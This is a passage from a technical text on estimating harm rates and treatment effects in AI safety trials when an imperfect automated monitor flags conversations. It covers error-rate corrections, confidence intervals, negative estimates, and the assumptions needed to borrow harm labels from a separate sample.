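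Monitor errors increase the required sample size much less when the outcome is common. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, did this calculation for a randomized trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The intervention was an email that prompted clinicians to discuss a patient's goals of care, and the outcome was whether the medical record mentioned such a discussion within 30 days. The trial's enrolment target had not allowed for misclassification. If about a third of the control patients had a recorded discussion, the smallest difference the trial could detect would be 5.4 percentage points with perfect reading of the records, and 7.6 points with a language model that had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 10.8%. Making up for the model's errors would take about twice as many patients, compared with 4.5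 times as many conversations in the running example.

Reading every record by hand would have taken an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 hours, so the researchers had people read only the passages the model had flagged, about 0.8% of the total. This removes false alarms if the readers are right, and with an estimated sensitivity of 92.6%, fairly few cases are missed. In the running example, reviewing all flags would reduce the required sample from 10,500 to 2,900 conversations per arm, and reviewers would have to read only about 240 conversations across both arms.

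### Confidence intervals for a corrected rate

A corrected estimate contains random error from both the trial and the labelled cases used to estimate the error rates. Many analyses ignore the second source. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists three common intervals that treat sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in these rates, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, argue that allowing for this uncertainty changes how to interpret surveys of COVID-19 infection.

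Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, bring an improved interval from epidemiology to language-model judges. Their estimator is the Rogan-Gladen correction with estimated error rates, applied to the share of answers that are correct. In the notation used here for harm, its variance is approximately

Var(*h*) = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²,

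where *n* is the number of cases in the trial arm, *m*₀ the number of labelled harmless cases and *m*₁ the number of labelled harmful ones. The first term reflects chance variation in the arm's flag rate, the second uncertainty about the false positive rate, and the third uncertainty about sensitivity.

Suppose that each arm of the running example has 10,000 conversations, and that the monitor flagged 30 of 1,000 labelled harmless cases and 80 of 100 labelled harmful ones. The standard error of the control arm's 2% estimate is then 0.75 percentage points. It would be 0.27 points if the error rates were treated as known. Uncertainty about the false positive rate contributes about 85% of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity only 2%, even though the labelled sample has ten times as many harmless cases as harmful ones. This is because nearly all conversations are harmless, so even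 a small uncertainty about how often the monitor flags them has a large effect on the estimate.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, with three adjustments that make it more reliable in small samples:

- The calculation adds about two flagged and two unflagged cases to the arm, and one right and one wrong verdict to each group of labelled cases.
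- The centre of the interval moves by 2 × 1.96² × [*h* × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ − (1 − *h*) × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀], with the adjusted counts in place of the original ones.
- Limits below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1.

This gives an interval from 0.4% to 3.4% for the control arm and from 0% to 2.4% for the treated arm.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. They varied the true rate from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points and ran 10,000 simulations at each setting. Each simulation had 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones, split equally between correct and incorrect answers. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every setting. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few settings. The simulations did not include true rates between 0% and 5%, where the running example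 and many real harms lie.

Another experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide may be tolerable for win rates between 20% and 85%, but they would be useless for a harm that affects 2% of conversations.

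### Confidence intervals for the effect

Most of the uncertainty in each arm of the running example comes from the same unknown false positive rate. If the true rate is higher than the estimate, both harm rates are too high by nearly the same amount, so the error almost cancels in the difference between them. The trial may therefore still have found a difference, even though the two arms' intervals overlap heavily.

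Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the standard error of a difference that uses shared error rates. Fiedler's version is for two models that answer the same questions. For arms with separate conversations, it becomes

SE² = [*r*₀(1 − *r*₀)/*n*₀ + *r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁] / (*s* − *f*)² + (*r*₁ − *r*₀)² × [*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)⁴.

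For a given true effect, both terms grow at the same rate despite the fourth power in the second, because the difference in flags is itself proportional to *s* − *f*.

With the same 1,100 labelled cases, the standard error of the effect is 0.370 points, compared with 0.366 if the error rates were known exactly. The 95% interval runs from −1.73 to −0.27, which excludes zero. The labels are therefore good enough to estimate the effect, even though they leave the level of harm in each arm very uncertain. Researchers who combined the two arms' standard errors as if the estimates were independent would get an interval from about −3.1 to +1.1 and miss the effect.

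Instead of a formula, some researchers use the bootstrap, redrawing the data at random thousands of times and recalculating the estimate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, redrew the papers and the classifier's error rates together. In a safety trial, each round must apply the same redrawn error rates to both arms, or the shared uncertainty will not cancel. If the trial assigned users to arms, the bootstrap should redraw users instead of single conversations.

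Measuring the error rates separately in each arm also loses the cancellation. Crayton (2026) did this in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, comparing two prompts with 48 audited responses each. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Separate rates are necessary if the monitor's errors differ between the arms, but they require many more labels.

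Which cases are most worth labelling also depends on whether the goal is to estimate a level or an effect. For the harm rate in the control arm, the best split under the variance formula is about 21 harmless cases for every harmful one. For the effect, it is more than two harmful cases for every harmless one, because most of the uncertainty in the scaling factor comes from the sensitivity estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using its error rates to decide how to split the remaining labels. Their rule is meant for single rates and assumes a nearly perfect judge. In the control arm, it would give only about eight harmless cases for every harmful one.

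If the labelled cases are a random subset of the trial's own cases, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves. Prediction-powered inference adjusts the monitor's average reading by its average error in the labelled subset.

### When the monitor is barely better than chance

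If sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the monitor flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, so the flag rate doesn't depend on the amount of harm and the correction divides by zero. If sensitivity is only slightly higher, the correction can be calculated, but it magnifies any error in the rates it uses. For example, when the difference *s* − *f* is 0.07, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimated harm by about 14 points.

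In one of Fiedler's tests on real data, a language-model judge, Mistral Large, read another model's reasoning on biology questions without seeing its final answer. It accepted 75% of the reasoning behind correct answers but also 65% of the reasoning behind wrong ones. The estimate of *s* − *f* was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance. The model it judged had answered 77% of the questions correctly, but the interval for that model's corrected accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. When that model was compared with a second one, using separate error rates to correct each model's accuracy, the true difference was +5 points and the interval ran from −64 to +53.

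Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* with a confidence interval and making weaker claims when *s* − *f* is low, but sets no threshold for an acceptable monitor. In practice, one can check whether the interval comes near zero. If it does, the standard error formulas are also unreliable, because they assume that the denominator varies little.

Even with a fairly good monitor, correction replaces a bias with extra noise. With 10,000 conversations per arm and the labelled cases described above, the root mean squared error is 0.37 points for the corrected effect and 0.36 for the raw difference in flags. With 100,000 per arm, correction roughly halves the error, from 0.25 to 0.13, because the bias in the raw difference does not shrink as the trial grows.

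Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ranked the six Chatbot Arena models. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the data as labelled cases, raw win rates reproduced the true ranking in 86% of trials, while corrected rates did so in only 46%. With 40% labelled, the corrected rates did better, at 75% against 61% for the raw rates. A trial report that gives both the raw and the corrected difference lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

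### Negative estimates

The correction gives a negative harm rate whenever an arm's flag rate is below the estimated false positive rate. This is common when harm is rare. In the treated arm of the running example, it would happen by chance about 9% of the time with 1,000 labelled harmless cases, and about a quarter of the time with 200.

Published evaluations handle this problem differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero if the share of flagged pairs is below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items belonged to a catalogue. For a set of films, the study estimated specificity from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. It kept the raw rates as its main result.

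Setting a negative rate to zero is reasonable when a report describes a single arm, because zero is the closest possible value. But an estimate of zero does not mean that the arm is free of harm, and the upper limit of the interval is more informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the corrected rate is zero or negative for any judge that is better than chance.

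To estimate the effect, researchers should subtract one arm's corrected rate from the other's without first setting negative rates to zero. If they assumed a false positive rate of 4% in the running example, the corrected rates would be 0.71% and −0.30%, and the difference of −1.01 points would be almost exactly right. Setting the negative rate to zero would shrink the difference to −0.71 points.

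If the whole interval for an estimated rate of harm lies below zero before truncation, the error rates used may be wrong for the trial. As Edwards and colleagues explain, no true rate of harm could produce the observed flag rate with that sensitivity and false positive rate. One possible reason is that the labelled cases contain more of the harmless text that the monitor wrongly flags than the trial does. Researchers who try a range of plausible error rates can discard the combinations that the observed flag rates rule out. In the running example, the treated arm's flag rate is 3.77%, so apart from sampling error, the shared false positive rate cannot be higher than that.

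## Using harm labels from a separate sample

The corrections so far took the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate as given. Often the only labelled cases come from another product, an earlier month or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to provoke harm. Such labels help only if some property of the monitor is the same in both samples, and the estimate of harm usually depends on which of the two main candidates for that property is assumed.

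### Two assumptions about what carries over

Let *R* be the monitor's reading of a case and *Y* the case's harm label, which this section treats as correct. The subscripts a and t denote the auxiliary sample and the trial. Dell and Rambachan (2026) set out both assumptions in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Outcome stability means that a given reading implies the same probability of harm in both samples:

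Prₐ(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *x*) = Prₜ(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *x*) for every reading *x*.

Researchers can then impute harm. They give each trial case the probability of harm that its reading had in the auxiliary sample, and take the average. If the readings are flags, this gives

*h*ₜ = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*,

where *r* is the flag rate in the trial, *p* the share of flagged auxiliary cases that are harmful, and *q* the share of unflagged ones that are harmful. Every reading that occurs in the trial must also occur in the auxiliary sample.

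Measurement stability means that harmful and harmless cases produce the same distribution of readings in both samples:

Prₐ(*R* = *x* | *Y* = *y*) = Prₜ(*R* = *x* | *Y* = *y*) for every reading *x* and for *y* = 0 and 1.

For flags, this means the monitor has the same sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* in both samples. Researchers can measure both rates in the auxiliary sample and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, *h*ₜ = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), to the trial.

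Both assumptions allow the base rate of harm to differ between the samples. Either assumption may hold only within groups, such as conversations in the same language. In that case, researchers estimate the harm rate in each group and average the rates, weighting each by the group's share of the trial.

Suppose the company in the running example has 10,000 labelled conversations from a red-team exercise, 10% of which are harmful. Suppose also that the monitor has the same error rates on these conversations as in the trial, so measurement stability holds.

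| Auxiliary sample | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 270 | 1,070 | 74.8% |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,730 | 8,930 | 2.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% |

The next table applies both formulas to the trial's flag rates of 4.54% and 3.77%.

| Assumption | Harm, control | Harm, treated | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement stability (correct here) | 2.00% | 1.00% | −1.00 |
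| Outcome stability | 5.53% | 4.97% | −0.56 |

Both rows use the same trial and labels. The safeguard halves harm, but imputation gives an estimated relative reduction of 10%.

### Why the two assumptions conflict

Bayes' rule shows that the assumptions are almost never both true. In terms of odds, it states that

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *x*) / Pr(*Y* = 0 | *R* = *x*) = [Pr(*R* = *x* | *Y* = 1) / Pr(*R* = *x* | *Y* = 0)] × [*h* / (1 − *h*)].

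Suppose that both assumptions hold and that each sample contains some harmful and some harmless cases. For any reading that both kinds of case can produce, outcome stability makes the left side equal in the two samples, and measurement stability makes the first factor on the right equal. The last factor, *h* / (1 − *h*), must then be equal too, so the base rates match. The only exception is a monitor that identifies harm perfectly, because no reading can come from both harmful and harmless cases.

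In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80 / 0.03 = 26.7. In the auxiliary sample, this turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 3 to 1, so 75% of flags are correct. In the control arm, it turns odds of 2 to 98 into about 0.54 to 1, so only 35% are correct.

Dell and Rambachan point out that research on algorithmic fairness contains the same result. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect risk score cannot have both the same error rates and the same meaning in each group.

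The proof also applies to the two arms of a trial. If an intervention changes the rate of harm, the arms have different base rates. Anyone who imputes harm in both arms from a single set of probabilities is therefore assuming that the monitor's error rates differ between the arms.

### The bias from choosing wrongly

The size of the mistake depends on the monitor's reliability, which the lecture defines as

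λ = Varₐ(E[*Y* | *R*]) / Varₐ(*Y*).

This is the share of the variation in the auxiliary harm labels that the readings account for. For flags, it equals (*s* − *f*) × (*p* − *q*), or 0.77 × 0.725 = 0.56 in the example.

If measurement stability holds but researchers impute harm under outcome stability, they will estimate

*h*ₐ + λ × (*h*ₜ − *h*ₐ)

instead of *h*ₜ. The estimate lies between the trial's true harm rate and the auxiliary one. To see why, consider what imputation does to single conversations. A harmful conversation has an 80% chance of a flag, so it receives an average imputed probability of 0.80 × 74.8% + 0.20 × 2.2% = 60%. A harmless one receives 4% on average. When the safeguard makes a harmful conversation harmless, the imputed number of harmful conversations therefore falls by 0.56 instead of 1.

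An auxiliary sample with the same base rate as the control arm would not solve the problem. If experts labeled a large random sample of the control arm's conversations, imputation would give the correct 2% for that arm but 1.73% for the treated arm, because the imputed probabilities do not reflect the fall in the share of correct flags. The estimated effect would be −0.27 points, which is worse than with the red-team labels. Rambachan and colleagues prove that this shrinkage occurs even if cases are assigned to the samples at random.

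The mistake is common. Rambachan and colleagues surveyed papers published in leading economics journals between 2015 and 2024 that measured outcomes with satellite images or similar data. In half of them, the researchers explicitly trained a predictor in one sample and compared its average predictions between the groups in another. Rambachan and colleagues estimate that, in the trial that paid farmers not to burn their fields, this method understates the effect of the payments by 47%.

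Imputation can reverse the sign of an average effect, not just shrink it, if reliability varies between groups. Suppose the safeguard lowers harm by 1 point in English conversations, where reliability is 0.2, and raises it by 0.5 points in an equal number of other conversations, where reliability is 0.6. The true average effect is −0.25 points, but imputation within each group gives +0.05. Imputation also hides the fact that a monitor is useless. If the readings carry no information about harm, every case receives the same probability, and the trial produces a precise estimate of zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction would require dividing by zero, so the problem would be easier to notice.

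The opposite mistake exaggerates differences. If outcome stability holds but researchers use the Rogan-Gladen correction, they will estimate

*h*ₐ + (*h*ₜ − *h*ₐ) / λ.

With the trial's flag rates, the true harm rates would then be 5.53% and 4.97%, and the correction would report an effect of −1.00 points instead of the true −0.56. The correction can also produce impossible rates. If 4% of an arm's conversations were harmful, outcome stability would imply a flag rate of 2.4%, which is below the false positive rate of 3%, so the corrected harm rate would be −0.7%.

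Imputation never gives a negative rate, but in the example its estimates must lie between 2.2% and 74.8%. Even an arm with no flags would have an estimated harm rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true rate in the treated arm.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, measured both mistakes with simulated data. They estimated the share of positive cases in a target dataset from labels in a base dataset, using a strong and a weak classifier. One method imputed labels, and the other, a mixture model, assumed measurement stability and searched for the share that best reproduced the observed scores.

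| Classifier | Assumption that holds | Base rate | True target rate | Imputation | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Measurement stability | 20% | 60% | 53% | 60% |
| Weak | Measurement stability | 20% | 60% | 24% | 61% |
| Strong | Outcome stability | 23% | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Weak | Outcome stability | 31% | 33% | 33% | 98% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak one by 36 to 65, so a better monitor gives some protection against choosing the wrong assumption. However, the simulated outcomes were much more common than most harms in a safety trial, and reliability falls as harm becomes rarer.

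### Choosing by cause and effect

In their lecture, Dell and Rambachan recommend asking whether the outcome produces the measurement or the measurement only predicts the outcome. A burned field reflects light differently, and there is a physical reason to expect the same in other regions, which suggests measurement stability. Records of mobile phone use can predict poverty, but they don't record its effects in the same direct way. If the link is only a correlation, Dell and Rambachan suggest starting from outcome stability.

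The same question can be asked of AI monitors. The answer depends on the harm label as well as on the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | What the harm label records | Causal order | Starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and logs after an agent has finished | Deleted or leaked data | The harm leaves a trace | Measurement stability |
| Users' complaints | Injury or loss | The harm leads to the complaint | Measurement stability |
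| The user's opening message | A harmful reply later on | The reading comes before the harm | Outcome stability |
| Advice in a transcript | Injury after the conversation | The advice may lead to injury | Outcome stability |
| A full transcript | Experts' verdict on that transcript | The text determines both | Neither by default |

The last row is the difficult case, and it describes many safety trials, including the running example. An expert's verdict does not cause the text, and the monitor's reading does not cause the verdict. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, distinguish "intrinsic" labels from "extrinsic" ones. In Wu and Resnick's example of product reviews, whether a reviewer recommends the product is intrinsic, because the opinion comes first and shapes the words. Whether other people find the review helpful is extrinsic,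 because they decide after reading it. Card and Smith argue that nearly all earlier methods for estimating proportions relied on an assumption that is invalid for many problems, particularly when people supply the labels.

Wu and Resnick show that using expert labels does not justify assuming outcome stability. Experts give identical texts the same label in any sample, but a monitor's flag groups together many different texts. Suppose that a monitor flags both instructions for self-harm and news reports about it, and that experts label the instructions harmful and the reports harmless. If most flags in the auxiliary sample are for instructions and most flags in the trial are for news reports, a flagged text is more likely to be harmful in the auxiliary sample than in the trial.

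Measurement stability can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of explicit instructions and 35% of subtle encouragement. If three quarters of the harmful conversations in the auxiliary sample are explicit and the rest are subtle, its sensitivity is 80%. If only half of those in the trial are explicit, its sensitivity there is 65%. For expert labels, measurement stability is most plausible when the two samples have a similar mix of harmful text and a similar mix of harmless text, and differ mainly in the proportion of text that is harmful.

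A different problem arises when the monitor intervenes. Suppose an agent's run stops whenever the monitor flags it, before any damage occurs. All remaining harm is then in unflagged runs, so the monitor's sensitivity to completed harm is zero, however good the monitor is. Its error rates and probabilities of harm would not carry over from a sample in which it flagged runs without stopping them.

How researchers choose cases for labelling also matters. If they choose at random among cases with the same monitor reading, the sample correctly estimates how often each reading goes with harm, but it can distort the monitor's error rates. Suppose that experts label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations from the control arm. They would find about 176 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and 2 among the rest. A direct count would put the monitor's sensitivity at 99% and its false positive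 rate at 39%, when the true rates are 80% and 3%. To correct this, researchers have to weight the two groups by their shares of all conversations. Wu and Resnick give the same warning about samples that over-represent some scores.

Choosing cases by label has the opposite effect. A sample of 200 randomly chosen harmful cases and 1,000 randomly chosen harmless ones preserves the monitor's error rates, but the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of each were chosen. Many tests of these methods build their datasets this way, which guarantees measurement stability, so they cannot show how often it holds in practice.

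### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have long used surrogate outcomes, which are early or cheap measurements, such as bone density, that stand in for later or costlier ones, such as fractures. In the standard theory, the treatment changes the surrogate, and the surrogate fully accounts for the change in the outcome. Measurement stability usually applies when the order is reversed, so that the treatment changes the outcome and the outcome changes the reading.

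Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, examine AI predictions as surrogates. In their main example, researchers train a model on untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then apply it to recordings that treated patients had before and after treatment, and compare the predicted risks. Two of the assumptions behind this method correspond closely to outcome stability:

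- Comparability: without treatment, the same recording implies the same risk in both groups of patients.
- Surrogacy: the same recording still implies the same risk after treatment.

Surrogacy requires an accurate prediction, but it also requires the treatment to act on heart failure in a way that shows up in the recording. The treated patients' data do not include the later outcomes, so researchers cannot use them to test this second requirement and have to argue from knowledge of how the treatment works. Dean and colleagues list cases in which a plausible surrogate misled doctors. The drugs flecainide and encainide reduced minor heart rhythm disturbances but increased deaths. Bisphosphonates raise bone density but also the risk of an unusual type of fracture.

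A safety trial could go wrong in the same way with a monitor that reads only the user's opening message. The monitor might predict harmful replies very well, because some requests are far riskier than others. But a safeguard that acts on the reply does not change the opening message. Apart from chance, both randomized arms would have the same flag rate, and the estimated effect would be zero even if the safeguard prevented every harmful reply.

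Surrogacy is easier to defend when AI only automates the measurement of an endpoint. Dean and colleagues give the example of software that scores tissue samples, where the tissue already contains the features that define the endpoint. Similarly, a full transcript contains the features that determine an expert's verdict on it, but a monitor's flag does not, because it discards most of the transcript.

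### How well predictors transfer

There is good evidence that predictors often lose accuracy outside the sample in which researchers developed them. The lecture cites a study by Proctor and colleagues, who predicted 115 social, economic and environmental variables from satellite images. When they chose the test locations at random, the median *R*² (the share of variance the predictions explained) was 0.44. It fell to 0.22 when they moved the test locations further from the training locations.

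Dell and Rambachan ran similar tests. They trained a model to predict living standards in 1,064 clusters of households in a 2022 Kenyan survey. Its predictions were only modestly worse elsewhere in Kenya. In Ethiopia, it lost about 80% of its advantage over guessing the average, and in the worst case it did worse than that guess. A model of forest cover in Uganda lost more accuracy the further its test years were from its training years, and it lost still more in a different region.

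These results show that a monitor's performance in one sample may not carry over to another, but they do not show which assumption fails. The running example's monitor has the same error rates in every sample, so measurement stability holds. Yet its reliability, the *R*² of the best prediction from its flags, is 0.56 when 10% of conversations are harmful and 0.27 when 2% are. Over the same change, the share of conversations it classifies correctly rises from 95.3% to 96.7%, so whether the monitor appears to improve or worsen depends on how accuracy is measured.

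A monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate can also change without changing its accuracy. In the control arm, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 3% would classify 96.7% of conversations correctly, and so would one with rates of 31% and 2%. If the monitor's rates changed from the first pair to the second, but researchers still used the first pair to correct its flag rate, they would get a harm rate of −0.5%.

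High accuracy also offers limited protection against bias. The lecture describes simulated conservation trials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Brazil and Indonesia, in which the area chosen for the programme had more forest than the auxiliary sample. The predictors ranked a random forested plot above a random unforested one at least 97.9% of the time. Methods that relied on measurement stability were still approximately unbiased, while the alternatives were severely biased. The simulations guaranteed measurement stability, so they show how much choosing the right assumption matters, but not how often measurement stability is the right one. In *The Measurement Revolution*, a review that accompanies the lecture, Dell and Rambachan (2026) call for benchmarks that directly test whether error rates or probabilities of harm carry over from one sample to another.

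### Threats for AI monitors

The lecture lists a new sensor, a different season and a changed processing method as threats to measurement stability in satellite data. AI monitors are subject to similar threats, some of which are easier to deal with than others.

| What changes between the samples | Possible consequence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's version or prompt | The same text gets a different reading | Run the trial's monitor on the stored auxiliary texts |
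| The user population | The mix of harmful and harmless texts changes | Estimate separately by language, topic or type of user |
| The monitored model | Harmful replies look different | Label new replies from that model |
| What happens after a warning sign | The same sign leads to harm more or less often | Collect new follow-up data |

Even a seemingly minor change of version or prompt can matter a great deal. The lecture describes a test in which researchers had several of OpenAI's GPT models sort 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy area, using various prompts. They then estimated how the labels related to facts such as the sponsor's party. The estimates differed in size, statistical significance and even sign, depending on the model and prompt. Companies also frequently retire old models, so the version used on the auxiliary sample may no longer be available for the trial. Researchers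 can still reuse the harm labels if they have kept the texts and can run the new version on them, but not if they have kept only the old readings, perhaps for privacy reasons.

A new user population can change the false positive rate, for example if more people ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects. This mainly distorts the estimated level of harm in each arm, because an error shared by both arms almost cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If sensitivity and the false positive rate are each the same in both arms, researchers need only the gap between these two rates to carry over from the labeled sample to estimate the effect.

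Replacing the monitored model can change that gap. If the new model's harmful replies are subtler and the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, the safeguard will reduce the flag rate by only 0.62 points. Dividing by the old gap of 0.77 gives an effect of −0.81 points instead of −1. Rerunning the monitor on the old texts does not reveal this problem, because none of them came from the new model.

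When a monitor forecasts harm, changes in how people respond to the warning signs can bias the imputation. Suppose a monitor detects signs of a mental health crisis in a conversation, and the label records whether the user later came to harm. If the company introduces a direct link to a crisis line after the labelled sample is collected but before the trial, the same signs may lead to harm less often. Imputation would then overstate harm in the trial, even though the monitor works exactly as before.

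If the monitor gives scores instead of flags, researchers can partly check measurement stability. If it holds, the distribution of scores in the trial should be a mixture of the distributions for harmful and harmless auxiliary cases. Outcome stability has no comparable check because it concerns harm labels, which the trial does not have.

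## Estimating the effect with borrowed labels

If measurement stability is the more plausible assumption, researchers can estimate the effect with a method that Rambachan and colleagues developed for satellite images and phone records. The researchers choose a function that turns the monitor's reading into a number, then calculate the difference in its average between the two arms. They divide this by the difference in its average between harmful and harmless cases in the auxiliary sample. For yes/no flags, the result is the correction already described. The method also works with scores and more detailed readings, which can make the estimate much more precise. Rambachan and colleagues also suggest using it with arrests, test scores and medical biomarkers, but they don't list AI monitors, so using it in a safety trial means adapting a method from economics.

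### What the method assumes

Two assumptions concern the monitor. Together they state that

Prₜ(*R* = *x* | *Y* = *y*, treated) = Prₜ(*R* = *x* | *Y* = *y*, control) = Prₐ(*R* = *x* | *Y* = *y*)

for every reading *x* and for *y* = 0 and 1. The equality between the trial and the auxiliary sample is measurement stability. The equality between the two arms means that the intervention has no direct effect on the readings and changes them only by changing how many cases are harmful.

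In the crop-burning trial, the contract must change the satellite image only by changing whether the field burns. In a safety trial, the safeguard must not change the probability that a harmless conversation gets a high score, or the probability that a harmful one does. This assumption is harder to defend for a safeguard than for a farming contract, because the safeguard alters the text that the monitor scores, while the contract itself does not appear in the satellite image.

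The other assumptions are more routine:

| Assumption | Meaning in a safety trial |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance decides which arm a case enters, and every case could have entered either arm |
| No interference | One user's assignment does not change the harm to another user, and the intervention stays the same throughout |
| Common outcomes | The auxiliary sample contains both harmful and harmless cases |
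| Coverage | Any reading can come from a harmful or a harmless case, in either arm and in either sample |
| Shared groups | If researchers estimate the effect separately by language or topic, both samples contain cases from every group |

The safeguard can have a different effect in each sample, and nobody in the auxiliary sample needs to have used it. But if the auxiliary sample includes harmful and harmless cases with the safeguard, and harmful and harmless cases without it, the method no longer needs the assumption of no direct effect, because researchers can estimate the harm rate in each arm using only the auxiliary cases that match that arm. The method does not require random assignment in the auxiliary sample, so those cases could come from a pilot with volunteers.

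An extension replaces random assignment with other designs. For example, a company may introduce a safeguard in some countries before others. Researchers can then use a difference-in-differences design, which assumes that, without the safeguard, harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries.

### Deriving the ratio

Let *H* be any numerical function of the reading, and let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be its averages among harmful and harmless cases. If a share *h* of an arm's cases are harmful, the average of *H* in that arm is

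*h* × *a*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *a*₀ = *a*₀ + (*a*₁ − *a*₀) × *h*.

Measurement stability allows researchers to take *a*₁ and *a*₀ from the auxiliary sample. The absence of a direct effect makes them the same in both arms, so *a*₀ drops out when researchers subtract the control arm's average, *A*₀, from the treated arm's, *A*₁:

*A*₁ − *A*₀ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

Random assignment ensures that, apart from chance, the difference in harm rates is the effect τ. Therefore

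τ = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀).

The numerator uses only data from the trial, and the denominator, referred to below as the gap, uses only data from the auxiliary sample. If *H* is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, *A*₁ and *A*₀ are the flag rates, *a*₁ is the sensitivity and *a*₀ is the false positive rate. In the running example, the ratio is −0.0077 / 0.77 = −0.01, or −1 percentage point.

The same reasoning works for several levels of harm, but it needs more information from the monitor. If reviewers distinguish between no harm, moderate harm and severe harm, the trial has two unknown effects, and researchers need at least two different functions of the reading to find them. A yes/no flag provides only one, so a drop in flags could reflect a reduction in either moderate or severe harm.

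### What full scores add

Suppose the monitor in the running example gives each conversation a high, medium or low score, and the company has been counting high and medium scores as flags. The scores are distributed as follows.

| Score | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.2% | 1.20% | 0.70% |
| Medium | 30% | 2.8% | 3.34% | 3.07% |
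| Low | 20% | 97.0% | 95.46% | 96.23% |

The sensitivity is still 80% and the false positive rate 3%, but high scores are much more reliable than medium ones. The next table compares four functions of the score. The last column shows how many conversations each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, ignoring random error in the auxiliary sample.

| Function | Value for high, medium, low | Difference between arms | Gap | Cases per arm |
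|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1, 1, 0 | −0.0077 | 0.77 | 10,500 |
| High scores only | 1, 0, 0 | −0.0050 | 0.50 | 5,900 |
| Probability of harm in the auxiliary sample | 0.97, 0.54, 0.02 | −0.0061 | 0.61 | 6,900 |
| Probability of harm in the trial | 0.79, 0.14, 0.003 | −0.0043 | 0.43 | 5,400 |

All four ratios equal −1 point before rounding, so the choice of function affects only the precision. Giving medium scores the same weight as high ones almost doubles the number of conversations needed, because most medium scores are false alarms.

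Imputation uses the probability of harm in the auxiliary sample. Comparing this probability directly between the arms would understate the effect, but dividing by the gap removes that bias. The probability is still not the most precise choice, because it gives medium scores too much weight. Among the red-team conversations, 10% are harmful and a medium score implies a 54% chance of harm. In the trial, with both arms combined, a medium score implies only a 14% chance.

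In the notation used here, the most precise function that Rambachan and colleagues derive is proportional to

[Prₐ(*x* | harmful) − Prₐ(*x* | harmless)] / {Prₜ(*x* | treated)/*n*₁ + Prₜ(*x* | control)/*n*₀ + τ² × [Prₐ(*x* | harmful)/*m*₁ + Prₐ(*x* | harmless)/*m*₀]},

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of cases in the arms, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless cases. The numerator is large for readings that are much more typical of harmful cases, and the denominator gives less weight to readings that add a lot of noise. When the effect is as small as in the running example, the term with τ² hardly matters, and the formula gives almost the same weights as the last row of the table.

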